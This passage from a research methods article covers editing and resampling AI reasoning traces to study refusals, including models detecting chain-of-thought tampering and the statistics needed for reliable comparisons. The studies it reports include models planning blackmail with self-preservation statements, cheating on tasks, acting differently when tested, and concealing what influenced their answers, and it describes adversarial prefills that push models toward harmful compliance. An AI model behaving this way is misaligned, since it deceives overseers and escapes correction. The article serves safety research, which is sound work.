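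One possible explanation is that plan shifts after off-policy text don't last, which wouldn't show in a 128-character window. Another is that a plan can shift in either direction. After the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model gave up on using the executive's passcode and considered exposing his affair to colleagues instead. If as many shifts lead towards blackmail as away from it, the blackmail rate would hardly change even though most insertions change the plan.

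The resampled examples in the paper also tend to be more specific. "However, that's speculative" dismisses the plan in the preceding sentence, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything. This difference, which also appears in the invented example about doubt, would produce larger effects for resampled text even if all the sentences were equally probable.

In mathematics, resampled sentences were the most likely to have no local effect, and handwritten sentences were the least likely. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Off-policy text therefore does not always have a weak effect, and whether it does in refusals needs testing.

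### When a deleted idea comes back

Cutting a sentence from a trace may not remove its idea, because the model can restate it a few lines later. Macar and colleagues measure this persistence with a resilience score. They regenerate the trace from the sentence in question and find the new sentence closest to it in meaning. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, they regenerate again from that new sentence. The score is the number of rounds before the idea stops reappearing. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, while planning statements lasted longer.

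They then measure how much a sentence S matters in two ways:

importance(S) = D[p(outcome | a different sentence replaces S) ‖ p(outcome | S present)]

importance++(S) = D[p(outcome | nothing similar to S from that point on) ‖ p(outcome | S present)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions *p* and *q* are. It is the sum of *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over all outcomes, and it is zero when the distributions are identical. Self-preservation statements scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 on importance++. For a decision split evenly between two outcomes, a score of 0.002 would correspond to a shift of about 3 percentage points. The researchers take these low scores as evidence that such statements do not drive the blackmail.

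The divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether replacing a sentence raised or lowered the refusal rate, which is a limitation in safety work. A rise from 60% to 80% gives a score of 0.092, and a fall from 60% to 40% gives 0.081. A safety team should also report the difference in refusal rates, with error bars that reflect the number of rollouts.

Importance++ carries a further risk, because it keeps only runs in which the idea never returns. Those runs may have been heading for a different decision anyway. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive the size of this kind of bias. Let A equal 1 if a run has the outcome of interest, and let C equal 1 if the researchers keep the run. The average of A among the runs they keep exceeds its average among all runs by

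Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

The formula is algebraic, so it holds for any data. Pan and Pan applied it to studies that edit a reasoning step and check whether the answer changes accordingly. These studies count only problems the model originally got right. In 1,000 runs of GLM-5.3 on arithmetic, that restriction raised the measured share of appropriate changes by 7.4 percentage points.

To apply this to refusals, suppose an experimenter deletes the sentence "The user might be a researcher" and generates 100 new runs. Half will end in refusal and half in compliance, regardless of whether the sentence appears. But a model that is about to comply tends to generate a justification first, so the idea returns in 80% of the compliant runs and only 20% of the refusals. The experimenter keeps the runs without it, which are 40 refusals and 10 compliant answers, so the deletion appears to have raised the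 refusal rate from 50% to 80%. The formula gives the same 30-point increase. The covariance is 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, and dividing by the 0.5 share of runs kept gives 0.30.

Keeping everything before the point where the idea returns, and regenerating from there, avoids most of this bias. The 50 runs heading for compliance would then stay in the sample without the justification, so refusals would remain at 50%. The resilience procedure mostly works this way. However, importance++ still leaves out runs in which the idea outlasts the permitted number of rounds, and those could be the runs most committed to one decision. Researchers who use importance++ should also report how many runs it left out and the result for all runs. Plain importance is much less exposed to this bias because it sorts runs only by the replacement sentence, which is generated first.

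### Experiments that favour off-policy text

In 2026 another group reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They edited traces in five settings with three models, trying among other things to prevent blackmail, cheating on tasks and changes of behaviour during tests. One method replaced certain phrases with prepared text. Another inserted the prepared text at random positions, on average about a tenth of a trace apart. The third, which they called on-policy resampling, regenerated the text whenever one of the phrases appeared, up to ten times, until the phrase was gone.

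Random insertion generally worked best. Replacing phrases was competitive only in the setting about cheating, and resampling was ineffective in all five settings.

Although both are called "resampling," these experiments differ greatly from those of Macar and colleagues, who selected sentences that expressed an idea. The later experiments only rejected sentences containing forbidden phrases. A model planning blackmail can continue with the same plan without using the word "leverage." Suppose 5% of the sentences a model might write next express doubt, and 30% contain a forbidden phrase. If the two groups don't overlap, rejecting the phrase raises the share that express doubt from 5% to 5/70, or about 7%, whereas selecting for doubt raises it to 100%.

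The off-policy conditions also differed. Random insertion could repeat its message several times in one trace, and a model may ignore one inserted sentence but not five. In one published example, a model returned to its original course after the first edit but not after the second. The prepared text could also be blunter than a handwritten doubt. In the setting about tests, it said outright that the model was not being tested.

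So the results don't contradict each other. To settle the matter, either group would have needed to insert the same idea at the same positions and the same number of times, and compare the experimenter's wording with sentences the model sampled at those positions. Neither did.

On harmful requests, compliance stayed near 0% with every method unless the experimenters also changed the prompt. The model refused almost immediately, which left very little reasoning to edit and little chance to change the outcome, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning has no influence or that the methods are equally weak. To compare methods, a safety team needs prompts on which the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies.

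### How models recover from foreign reasoning

How well models recover from longer stretches of reasoning they did not write varies widely. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and programming. They began each trace with empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, or a wrong solution. When asked whether such passages were helpful, the larger models recognized almost all the unrelated ones as unhelpful. But when the same passages were placed at the start of their own traces, the models' accuracy dropped sharply, in the most extreme case by 92% of its original value.

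Yang and colleagues inspected 30 cases in which the largest model failed after a short unrelated passage was inserted. In 28 of them, the model had continued with the inserted topic. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after wrong solutions and full passages about an altered question raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but only to about half its normal level at most. The smallest model was more robust than the largest to short unrelated passages. Similarly, when the inserted text concerned a harmful request, the smallest model in each of the three families tested was the most robust.

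Von Recum and colleagues edited nine models' own reasoning traces at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They used seven kinds of edit, including random characters, paragraphs from Wikipedia and false mathematical facts, and sampled eight continuations from each edited trace. In most cases the models recovered almost completely and went on to solve the problems, although the researchers had chosen only problems that all nine could solve.

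Li and Goyal varied the position of the foreign passage, and their results help to explain the disagreement. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 recovered 21.0% of the time when the passage came at the start, 70.5% when it came a fifth of the way in and 90.5% at three-fifths. Models usually restate the question at the beginning, and when Li and Goyal kept the model's own first paragraph and inserted the passage after it, recovery at the earliest position rose from 21.0% to 74.5%. Yang and colleagues inserted their passages before the model had written anything, whereas von Recum and colleagues always kept some of the model's own reasoning.

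Recovery also differs greatly between models, and more capable models don't necessarily recover more often. Of Li and Goyal's 15 models, AM-Thinking-32B had the highest mathematics benchmark scores but recovered only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B, a far smaller model, recovered 98.4% of the time. Average recovery across models was only 59.1% on programming problems. An experimenter therefore can't assume that an insertion is harmless to one model just because another recovered from it.

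How much a model can reason after an insertion probably matters too. In Lin and colleagues' study of models that steer vehicles and robots, replacing a model's entire trace with an incorrect one lowered its navigation score from 72.14% to 11.84%. The model had to choose an action straight after the false reasoning, with no chance to correct it. A language model forced to stop reasoning soon after an insertion similarly has little chance to correct the inserted text.

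When a model does recover, its unchanged answer is easy to misread as a sign that its reasoning had no effect. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) had a GPT-4o-based agent continue from a contradicted reasoning step. In an audit of 30 traces, the answer stayed essentially the same in about 77% of cases, which Khanzadeh takes as proof that the reasoning is a kind of theatre. But Khanzadeh also notes that the agent often spotted the contradiction later and returned to its usual answer. In those cases, the later reasoning affected the outcome by undoing the edit.

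Text edits can also overstate a step's influence. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), editing the text of a step changed the answer in 88.2% of 873 cases, 11.4 percentage points more than a matched test inside the network. The answer changed only after the text edit in 111 cases and only in the internal test in 14. However, the internal test worked at a single layer and may have missed some of the step's real influence.

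### What resampling cannot reach

Resampling avoids implausible text only when the idea to be inserted is one the model sometimes produces on its own. If an idea appears in a share *p* of samples, the experimenter needs 1/*p* draws on average to get it once. At 2%, each insertion takes 50 draws on average, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes 149. In the running example, one insertion in each of 200 traces would require about 10,000 draws, and five insertions per trace would require about 50,000. Each draw can be as short as a sentence, but the experimenter must still check its content and then generate full rollouts. Macar and colleagues name the amount of computation required as the main limitation of their approach.

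Resampling can't test the effect of an idea that never appears in the model's reasoning. For example, a team might want to know whether a model that always complies would refuse if it considered possible victims. If the model never considers them on its own, the team can only find out by inserting a sentence about them. Off-policy text is appropriate in this case, provided the team attributes the result to that sentence and not to the model's usual reasoning.

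Sampling settings can also prevent a model from expressing an idea. Macar and colleagues used a top-p value of 0.95, a common setting under which the model picks each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. A sentence that needs a token outside that set cannot appear, however many samples the team draws.

This bears directly on forced continuation. Blocking the closing marker without adding a word, as Ri and colleagues did, gives the same result as redrawing the next token until it is something other than the marker. Each remaining token's probability becomes

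p(token) / (1 − p(marker)).

If the marker has a probability of 98%, blocking it raises the probability of a token at 0.5% to 25%. Redrawing until another token appears would take about 50 attempts, while blocking requires no extra attempts. With top-p at 0.95, redrawing would never succeed, because the marker alone fills the permitted set. Blocking works only if the software removes the marker before it applies that limit. Blocking is still the best available approximation to on-policy lengthening, since the model generates every word. But the model would have written the resulting reasoning in only one run in fifty, or one in a thousand if the marker were at 99.9%.

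### When only the long traces contain foreign text

In most forced-continuation experiments, only the long condition contains inserted text, so any effect of that text looks like an effect of length. Inserted text can also hide a real effect of length if the model uses the extra tokens to reason about the insertion. Von Recum and colleagues measured how much longer traces became after an edit, not counting the inserted text. A Wikipedia paragraph lengthened them by more than 200% on average across the nine models. The median was 158%, and two models with increases of over 600% raised the average. In the running example, suppose the real benefit is 7 points for every 3,500 tokens the model uses to reason about the request. If it uses 2,000 of its 3,500 extra tokens to work out why a strange passage is in its trace, only 1,500 are left for the request, and the team measures a benefit of 3 points.

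Edits can shorten reasoning too. When another model paraphrased the first tenth of a trace, keeping its meaning, four of five models then wrote traces about 60% shorter. The paraphrase had removed expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same assertive style and made more mistakes. A plot of accuracy against length in these runs would make the drop in accuracy look like an effect of shorter reasoning, when the change in style may have caused it.

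Von Recum and colleagues' results for Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus require particular caution. The model wrote traces about 400% longer even after a correct reasoning step from another model was inserted, nearly the same increase as after a false fact. Something about the procedure may have lengthened the traces regardless of what text was inserted. Cutting and restarting the trace without inserting anything would help test this.

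Even a familiar word can have different effects depending on the text before it. On logic problems, von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after their edits and measured the share of cases in which at least five of eight continuations were correct. For edits early in the trace, "Wait" raised that share by 20.5 points after unrelated reasoning but by only 0.6 points after a correct step from another model. The effect of "Wait" in a forced-continuation experiment may therefore depend on how sound the model's reasoning was when it tried to stop.

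Putting the same insertion in both conditions seems an obvious remedy, but it works only if the insertion has the same effect at both lengths. Suppose the team inserts a handwritten sentence about consequences after 400 tokens in every trace. In the short condition, the model has 100 tokens left and refuses more often. In the long one, it has 3,600 tokens in which to return to its usual decision:

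| Length of the trace | No inserted sentence | Sentence inserted after 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 70% refusals | 80% refusals |
| 4,000 tokens | 70% refusals | 72% refusals |

Without the inserted sentence, reasoning length has no effect on refusals. When both short and long traces contain it, longer reasoning appears to lower refusals by 8 points. When only the long traces contain it, longer reasoning appears to raise refusals by 2 points. To separate the effect of length from the effect of the sentence, the team needs to test all four combinations of short or long reasoning with or without the sentence. It can produce long traces without the sentence by blocking the closing marker and adding no text.

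## Models that notice inserted or cut text

A model may notice that a sentence was inserted into its reasoning trace and change its answer because of the tampering, regardless of the sentence's content. If this happens more often in long traces than in short ones, the experimenter will mistake it for an effect of length.

### Four reactions that look alike

Suppose a team inserts "The user is probably a researcher, so I should help" into a model's reasoning about a request it normally refuses. The model shows detection if the team later asks whether all of the reasoning was its own and it correctly says no. It shows unprompted disavowal if it disowns the sentence without being asked, and resistance if it still refuses the request, whether or not it mentions the sentence.

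The last reaction is plain disagreement. The model may take the inserted sentence for its own earlier thought and reject it as a bad argument. Disagreement often causes resistance, so a return to refusal does not show that the model noticed the insertion.

### Measuring detection and resistance

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these reactions by using everyday choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, instead of harmful content. A model that declines to continue a passage about taking over the world may simply object to its content. They wrote 1,527 questions, asked each model every question in seven wordings, and kept only the questions on which that model always chose the same option. Eight models had enough stable preferences to stay in the study, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had 652.

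The researchers then tampered with the model's side of the conversation in three ways. In the first, they inserted the start of a reasoning trace, cut off mid-sentence. In the second, they inserted roughly the first 25 words of an answer, also cut off. In the third, they made up a complete earlier answer and had the user ask for a final choice.

Each kind of tampering used either opposite-direction text, which supported the option the model normally rejects, or same-direction text, which supported its usual choice. The same-direction text is just as foreign but doesn't conflict with the model's usual choice, so it serves as a control for disagreement.

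Another model, GPT-5, judged whether the final answer departed from the inserted position. It counted hedged answers as resistance too. To measure detection, the researchers asked the model afterwards whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, and required an immediate answer. They scored the replies by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of tampered runs flagged + share of untouched runs accepted).

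Guessing gives 50%. With opposite-direction text in its reasoning, Opus 4.5 scored 67.6%. It flagged no untouched runs, so it must have flagged about 35% of the tampered ones. It resisted in 48.6%. Combining these totals with the two mixed cases that Wang and colleagues report gives this breakdown:

| Claude Opus 4.5, altered reasoning | Resisted | Followed the inserted text |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the tampering when asked | 24% | 11% |
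| Did not flag it | 25% | 40% |

In about half of the cases where the model resisted the text, it did not flag it. An experimenter who only asked the model about tampering would have missed these cases. With altered answer openings, Opus 4.5 flagged the text but followed it anyway in 28% of runs, and resisted without flagging it in 12%. With an invented earlier answer, those shares were 4% and 28%.

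Across all models, kinds of tampering and directions, detection accuracy and resistance correlated at only 0.08, so models that detect more tampering don't generally resist more. Detection and resistance can still be related across a single model's runs. In the table, Opus 4.5 resisted in 69% of flagged runs and 38% of the others.

Resistance may have caused some of the detection, because the model answered first and judged the text afterwards. A run in which it had changed course therefore contained reasoning for one option and an answer for the other. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged altered reasoning, it cited an internal contradiction of this kind in 16% of cases.

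### Style gives text away, content provokes resistance

Direction had a large effect on resistance and a small one on detection. Wang and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For Opus 4.5, opposite-direction text multiplied the odds of resistance by 32.4 and the odds of detection by 1.74. For example, if the model resisted same-direction text 3% of the time and detected it 25% of the time, those rates would rise to 50% and 37% with opposite-direction text. Direction strongly predicted resistance in all eight models.

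To test the effect of style, the researchers had other models rephrase the inserted text while keeping its arguments. Rephrasing multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and by 22.7 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but made no difference for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On average, rephrasing had almost no effect on resistance once the researchers accounted for direction.

Imitating the model's style had the opposite effect. When the model that wrote the insertions first saw five of the subject's unaltered answers, Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for altered reasoning and from 35% to 0% for altered answer openings. Resistance also fell, but by less. A team can therefore make insertions much harder to detect and still find that some runs return to the usual answer.

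The most important result for safety experiments is from a follow-up with 331 questions about ethics and traits such as seeking power. Opus 4.5's resistance to altered reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to guessing. In the 493 continuations where it resisted, the model almost never said that it had not written the inserted text. It usually treated the text as its own mistake or objected to the question. Refusals of harmful requests are probably more like these cases than like a choice between video games. If so, a team could find almost no detection even when most runs resist the edit.

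Wang and colleagues sorted questions by how consistently Opus 4.5 had answered them and found that resistance rose steeply with consistency, while detection hardly changed. But experiments also need prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, and the model has no clear usual behaviour on those. A team may need some prompts of each kind.

### The answer depends on the question

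In 2025 Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues published the post *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering* ("CoT", for chain of thought, is another term for the reasoning trace). Detection rates vary enough between models and questions for both this finding and the Opus 4.5 results to hold, although the two seem to conflict. Four of the eight models that Wang and colleagues tested, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, flagged almost nothing when asked the standard question.

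Detection also depends on how that question is worded. With the strongest prompting the researchers tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of altered reasoning. It did better when it could reason before answering, and when the question explained how insertion works and what to look for. It did worse when the question asked only whether the model had written every word, without mentioning insertion.

A model that rarely flags inserted text may still be able to detect it. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of insertions written in capital letters with many exclamation marks, but 96% of those in a cutesy internet dialect. The researchers warn that such extreme styles may draw a model into role-play, so these rates aren't comparable with the main results.

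Warning a model in advance changes its behaviour. A system prompt about possible insertions raised Opus 4.5's resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on the kind of tampering. In the version with an earlier answer, the share of untampered runs that counted as resisting also rose from 1% to 12%. Asking about tampering after the final answer avoids this problem, because the question can't affect an answer the model has already given.

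Models almost never mention tampering unless asked. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, in which they had either replaced one of the assistant's turns or left it alone. They asked the models for the probability of tampering and measured how often a replaced turn got a higher probability than an original turn. Claude Opus 4.6 scored best, at 0.80, where guessing would score 0.5. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, fewer than 1% of any model's continuations mentioned tampering. Africa, Souly and colleagues, an overlapping group, had also described the ability in *Prefill awareness* as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous. Searching traces for remarks about tampering will therefore miss nearly all the detection that a direct question would reveal.

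The newest models in these experiments were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Among the Claude models, scores on the shared conversations rose from 0.52 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.80 for Opus 4.6. Later models may well detect more, so a team should measure the detection rate for the model it uses.

### Visible thinking and native reasoning

Closed models often don't let outsiders write into their native reasoning. For those models, Wang and colleagues inserted the reasoning in the visible response, after a tag that marks the start of thinking. This is an important limit on the main figures for Opus 4.5 because, as they acknowledge, the inserted text is not equivalent to a hidden trace.

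The visible tag was itself a cue. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged altered reasoning, it cited an odd structure 97% of the time, and it mostly meant the tag. The tag is probably not the whole explanation, because the published examples of untouched responses also contain one, and the model flagged no untouched responses. The model's explanations may also be wrong about what led to its answer. Still, the 67.6% figure could be too high or too low for edits to a native trace.

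Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, edited native traces from three open models. They asked each model for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and planted in the trace a reason to leave out an item that the model otherwise almost always included. The reason was either extreme (hatred of humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name). They then asked the model why the item was missing.

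| Model | Item still listed: extreme reason | Item still listed: plausible reason | Admitted influence: extreme reason | Admitted influence: plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without a planted reason, all three models listed the item more than 99% of the time, so the first two columns of figures measure resistance. Resistance was low, especially in the Qwen models.

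The last two columns count an answer as an admission only if it stated the planted reason and presented it as part of the model's own decision. A model that correctly said someone else had inserted the reason would have failed that test, so these columns do not measure detection. Hao and colleagues conclude that models conceal what influenced them. Their figures show that the explanations were unreliable, but a model could give the same explanations whether or not it could tell that the text had been inserted.

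A small case study also compared the effects of putting the same hint in different places. When the hint was in the user's prompt, the model treated it as the user's wish. When it was in the system prompt, the model treated it as something about "the assistant's" thinking. The model adopted the hint in the first person only when it was in the reasoning trace. This is another reason to doubt that results from visible thinking carry over to native traces.

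### When recognition is really disapproval

Detection is even harder to separate from disagreement in experiments on harmful requests. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested ten open models on 1,085 harmful prompts. They made each model begin its answer with text favouring compliance, then asked it whether the answer was intended or accidental. Among prompts where the inserted text changed whether the model refused, the models labelled an average of 25.3% of the resulting answers as intended.

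Some models also disown answers that nobody has altered, so the researchers subtracted how often a model claimed altered answers as its own from how often it claimed natural ones. The gap was largest in Qwen3-14B, at 74.1 points, and small or negative in models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. But when the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, Qwen3-14B and two other Qwen models denied it almost every time, for altered and natural answers alike, so the gap on that question was zero. Qwen3-14B's large gap on the first question therefore may not mean that it is good at recognising foreign text.

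When the models disowned an answer, they mostly cited safety or their practice of refusing such requests, which suggests that they disagreed with the answer. Nguyen and colleagues then edited six models to remove a pattern of internal activity linked to refusal, and the gap on the first question fell to nearly zero. Removing a random pattern also reduced the gap in most cases, so the edit may have done some general damage. Even so, much of what looked like recognition seems to have been disapproval of harmful content. Safety teams should therefore ask directly about tampering rather than treat "I didn't mean that" as detection.

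Training models to answer the first question correctly did not improve their answers about tampering, and it raised the attack success rate in most models when the experimenters inserted text again.

### False leads

A model can correctly deny writing a text because of a cue unrelated to authorship. Wang and colleagues found that their evaluation program added hidden tags to messages written by GPT-5.2 when it reloaded saved conversations. The tags did not appear in the transcript viewer, but the models received them, and Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that it had not written the text. On chat transcripts, its attribution rate was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. On programming tasks, the rate was lower with the tags (43%) than without them (51%), but the difference was only about four of 47 transcripts.

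The quality of the work also misled the models. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones, regardless of who had written them. In one case, Gemini claimed to remember the whole thought process behind a successful repair by a Claude model. In a refusal experiment, a model might similarly disown compliant answers and claim refusals because it would be expected to refuse. Detection would then appear to correlate with compliance even if the model couldn't recognise foreign text at all.

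Models also differ in how readily they answer "not me". Opus 4.6 gave that answer for nearly all the programming transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. Without unaltered runs for comparison, it would have seemed excellent at detecting altered ones.

The same problem affects the most safety-relevant result. The researchers showed models 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something plainly wrong, such as sabotaging research, and presented the agent's messages as the model's own. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of them. But the researchers had no comparable transcripts of Opus 4.5's own misconduct, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly answer "not me" to those.

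### Noticing an edit and noticing a test

A model can recognise that it is in a test without noticing any edit. In the follow-up on ethics and power, Opus 4.5 once objected that it seemed to be facing "a test statement about power-seeking", but it did not recognise that the inserted text was not its own. A model could also notice an odd sentence and attribute it to a software fault, without suspecting a test.

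Needham and colleagues studied test awareness separately in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), whose title states the main finding. Such awareness doesn't require tampering, since an implausible scenario or a familiar style of prompt could be enough.

Noticing edits and recognising a test distort a length experiment differently. A model can react to edits only in the conditions that contain them. A suspicious prompt is present at both lengths, so a model that recognises the test at once may refuse nearly everything in both conditions, which would hide any real effect of length. If the model instead needs a few thousand tokens to recognise the test, longer reasoning would increase refusals in the experiment, but the benefit might disappear in ordinary use.

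Wang and colleagues faced this ambiguity with the 500 transcripts of misconduct. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the bad behaviour in about 94% of cases, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. The refusal rate alone can't show whether the newer model behaves better or is better at recognising misconduct, text it didn't write, or tests.

### How detection can make length look protective

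In the invented experiment, suppose the model refuses 70% of the 200 harmful prompts at either length when nobody edits its reasoning. The team leaves the short traces unedited and inserts text only into the long ones. In 20% of the long runs, the model notices the inserted text and refuses out of caution. It would have refused in 28 of these 40 runs anyway and complied in the other 12. Refusals therefore rise from 140 to 152, or 76%, and longer reasoning appears to raise the refusal rate by 6 points.

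Editing both conditions helps only if the edits affect both equally. Forced continuation makes that unlikely, because longer traces usually need more insertions. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of noticing each insertion, independently of the others, and refuses whenever it notices one. With one insertion in the short trace and four in the long one, the chances of noticing at least one are 5% and 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%. Since 30% of runs would otherwise comply, refusals rise by 1.5 points in the short condition and 5.6 in the long one, so the team would still report a benefit of about 4 points.

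The short condition also contains cues that a model could notice, such as the abrupt end of a forced stop. Wang and colleagues' question about inserted text is poorly suited to detecting whether the model noticed a forced stop, because nearly all the remaining text is the model's own. A team using forced stops should also ask the model whether someone ended its reasoning early. A model that resists altered reasoning can also produce a longer trace. In 71.5% of the continuations where Opus 4.5 resisted altered reasoning, it used a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection" before changing course. Models also wrote much longer traces after some edits in the mathematics experiments by von Recum and colleagues.

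### Controls for detection and resistance

The team should edit both conditions and match the number of insertions, their wording and their distance from the end of the reasoning as closely as it can. If forced continuation makes the number of insertions unequal, the team can vary that number while keeping the reasoning length fixed. If a 4,000-token trace with four insertions produces more refusals than one of the same length with a single insertion, the insertions affect refusals independently of length.

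Same-direction edits, which support what the model would do anyway, help separate a reaction to interference from a reaction to an argument. They are most informative on prompts the model usually answers, where researchers insert a sentence in favour of answering. If refusals rise, the model is hardly following the sentence and has little reason to disagree with it, so it is more likely that the interference made it more cautious. This test would reveal nothing on prompts the model always refuses, because refusals couldn't rise any further.

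Cutting and restarting traces without changing them also helps here, if the procedure includes any saving and reloading used for the edited traces. It gives the false positive rate for detection and exposes artefacts such as the hidden tags. The team should also read the raw text that the software sends to the model, since a transcript viewer may leave out the characters that the model reacts to.

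Finally, the team should report detection and resistance separately for each length, in a four-cell table like the one for Opus 4.5. Discarding the runs the model flags may not remove the whole faked effect. Suppose a follow-up question in the invented experiment catches half of the 40 runs in which the model noticed the edit. All 20 flagged runs ended in refusal, so discarding them leaves 132 refusals in 180 runs, or 73.3%. More than half of the 6-point faked effect remains, in a sample that appears free of detected tampering.

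## How many samples a reliable comparison needs

The team estimates refusal rates from a limited number of rollouts, so chance alone can produce differences as large as the ones it is looking for. Most of the worked examples so far left out this sampling error.

### From one prompt to a sample size

Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability *p*, and the team runs *n* independent rollouts. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

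SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

At a refusal rate of 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 16 points with 10 rollouts and 5 points with 100. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, so with 5 refusals in 10 rollouts it runs from about 19% to 81%.

To plan a comparison, the team chooses the smallest difference δ that it wants to detect. It also sets a significance level, the chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and the power, the chance of detecting a true difference of size δ. The usual choices are 5% and 80%, which correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 of the normal distribution. Each condition then needs

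*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / δ²

independent rollouts. Separating 80% from 75% takes 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.05², or about 1,090 per condition. Separating 80% from 70% takes about 290.

The invented experiment has 200 answers per condition and refusal rates of 62% and 74%. If the answers are independent, the 12-point difference has a standard error of 4.6 points and a confidence interval from 3 to 21 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the team would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it were at least about 13 points, and many of the faked effects in earlier examples were only 4 to 8 points.

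### Prompts, traces and continuations

The formula above assumes independent rollouts, but several answers to the same prompt resemble one another, and several answers from the same trace resemble one another even more. With *P* prompts, *M* traces per prompt and *N* continuations per trace, the variance of the average refusal rate (the square of its standard error) is

V(prompt) / *P* + V(trace) / *PM* + V(continuation) / *PMN*.

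V(prompt) measures how much refusal rates differ between prompts. V(trace) measures how much the chance of refusal differs between traces for the same prompt, and V(continuation) is the variation that remains once the trace is fixed. More continuations reduce only the last term. In this invented case, the three variances are 0.10, 0.13 and 0.01:

| Prompts | Traces per prompt | Continuations per trace | Answers | Standard error |
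|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 200 | 1 | 10 | 2,000 | 3.4 points |
| 200 | 10 | 1 | 2,000 | 2.4 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.1 points |

Sampling ten continuations of each trace adds almost no precision if the trace largely determines the outcome, because the ten answers will be nearly identical. Treating the 2,000 answers from 200 traces as independent would then give a standard error of 1.1 points instead of 3.4. Yamaguchi and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.003 in GPT-OSS-20B with the trace fixed, which suggests that one continuation per trace is often enough, at least for unaltered traces.

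Sampling more traces per question also helps only up to a limit. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a test whose questions have success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

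Prompts can be related too. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by assuming the questions were independent. Safety benchmarks have a similar structure. One set of 1,212 prompts from HarmBench combines 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates, so it contains far fewer than 1,212 independent requests. The analysis should group prompts that share a request or template.

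The formula extends to other choices in an experiment, such as the automated grader. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three language models graded 141 prompt-and-response pairs based on a safety benchmark. Differences involving the choice of grader accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score, while variation between repeated calls to the same grader accounted for less than 0.5%. In the paper's safety and political examples, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small. Adding prompts doesn't remove this error. It affects a comparison of two reasoning lengths less, because a grader that is equally strict about both shifts both rates together.

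### Using the same prompts in both conditions

If the team tests different prompts at each length, one set may happen to be easier to refuse. Using the same prompts removes most of this variation. Miller's sample-size formula for a paired comparison, with *K* rollouts per prompt in each condition, is

*P* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²(short)/*K* + σ²(long)/*K*) / δ².

Here σ² is the average variance between rollouts of the same prompt, and ω² is the variance, across prompts, of the true difference between the conditions. If longer reasoning changed every prompt's refusal rate by the same amount, ω² would be zero.

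Suppose that in the invented experiment, refusal rates vary between prompts with a variance of 0.10 in each condition, and the two sets of rates have a correlation of 0.9. Then ω² is 0.10 + 0.10 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.02, and 200 prompts per condition give these results:

| Design | Standard error of the difference | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts, 1 rollout each | 4.6 points | 13.0 points |
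| Same prompts, 1 rollout each | 3.5 points | 9.9 points |
| Different prompts, 10 rollouts each | 3.3 points | 9.4 points |
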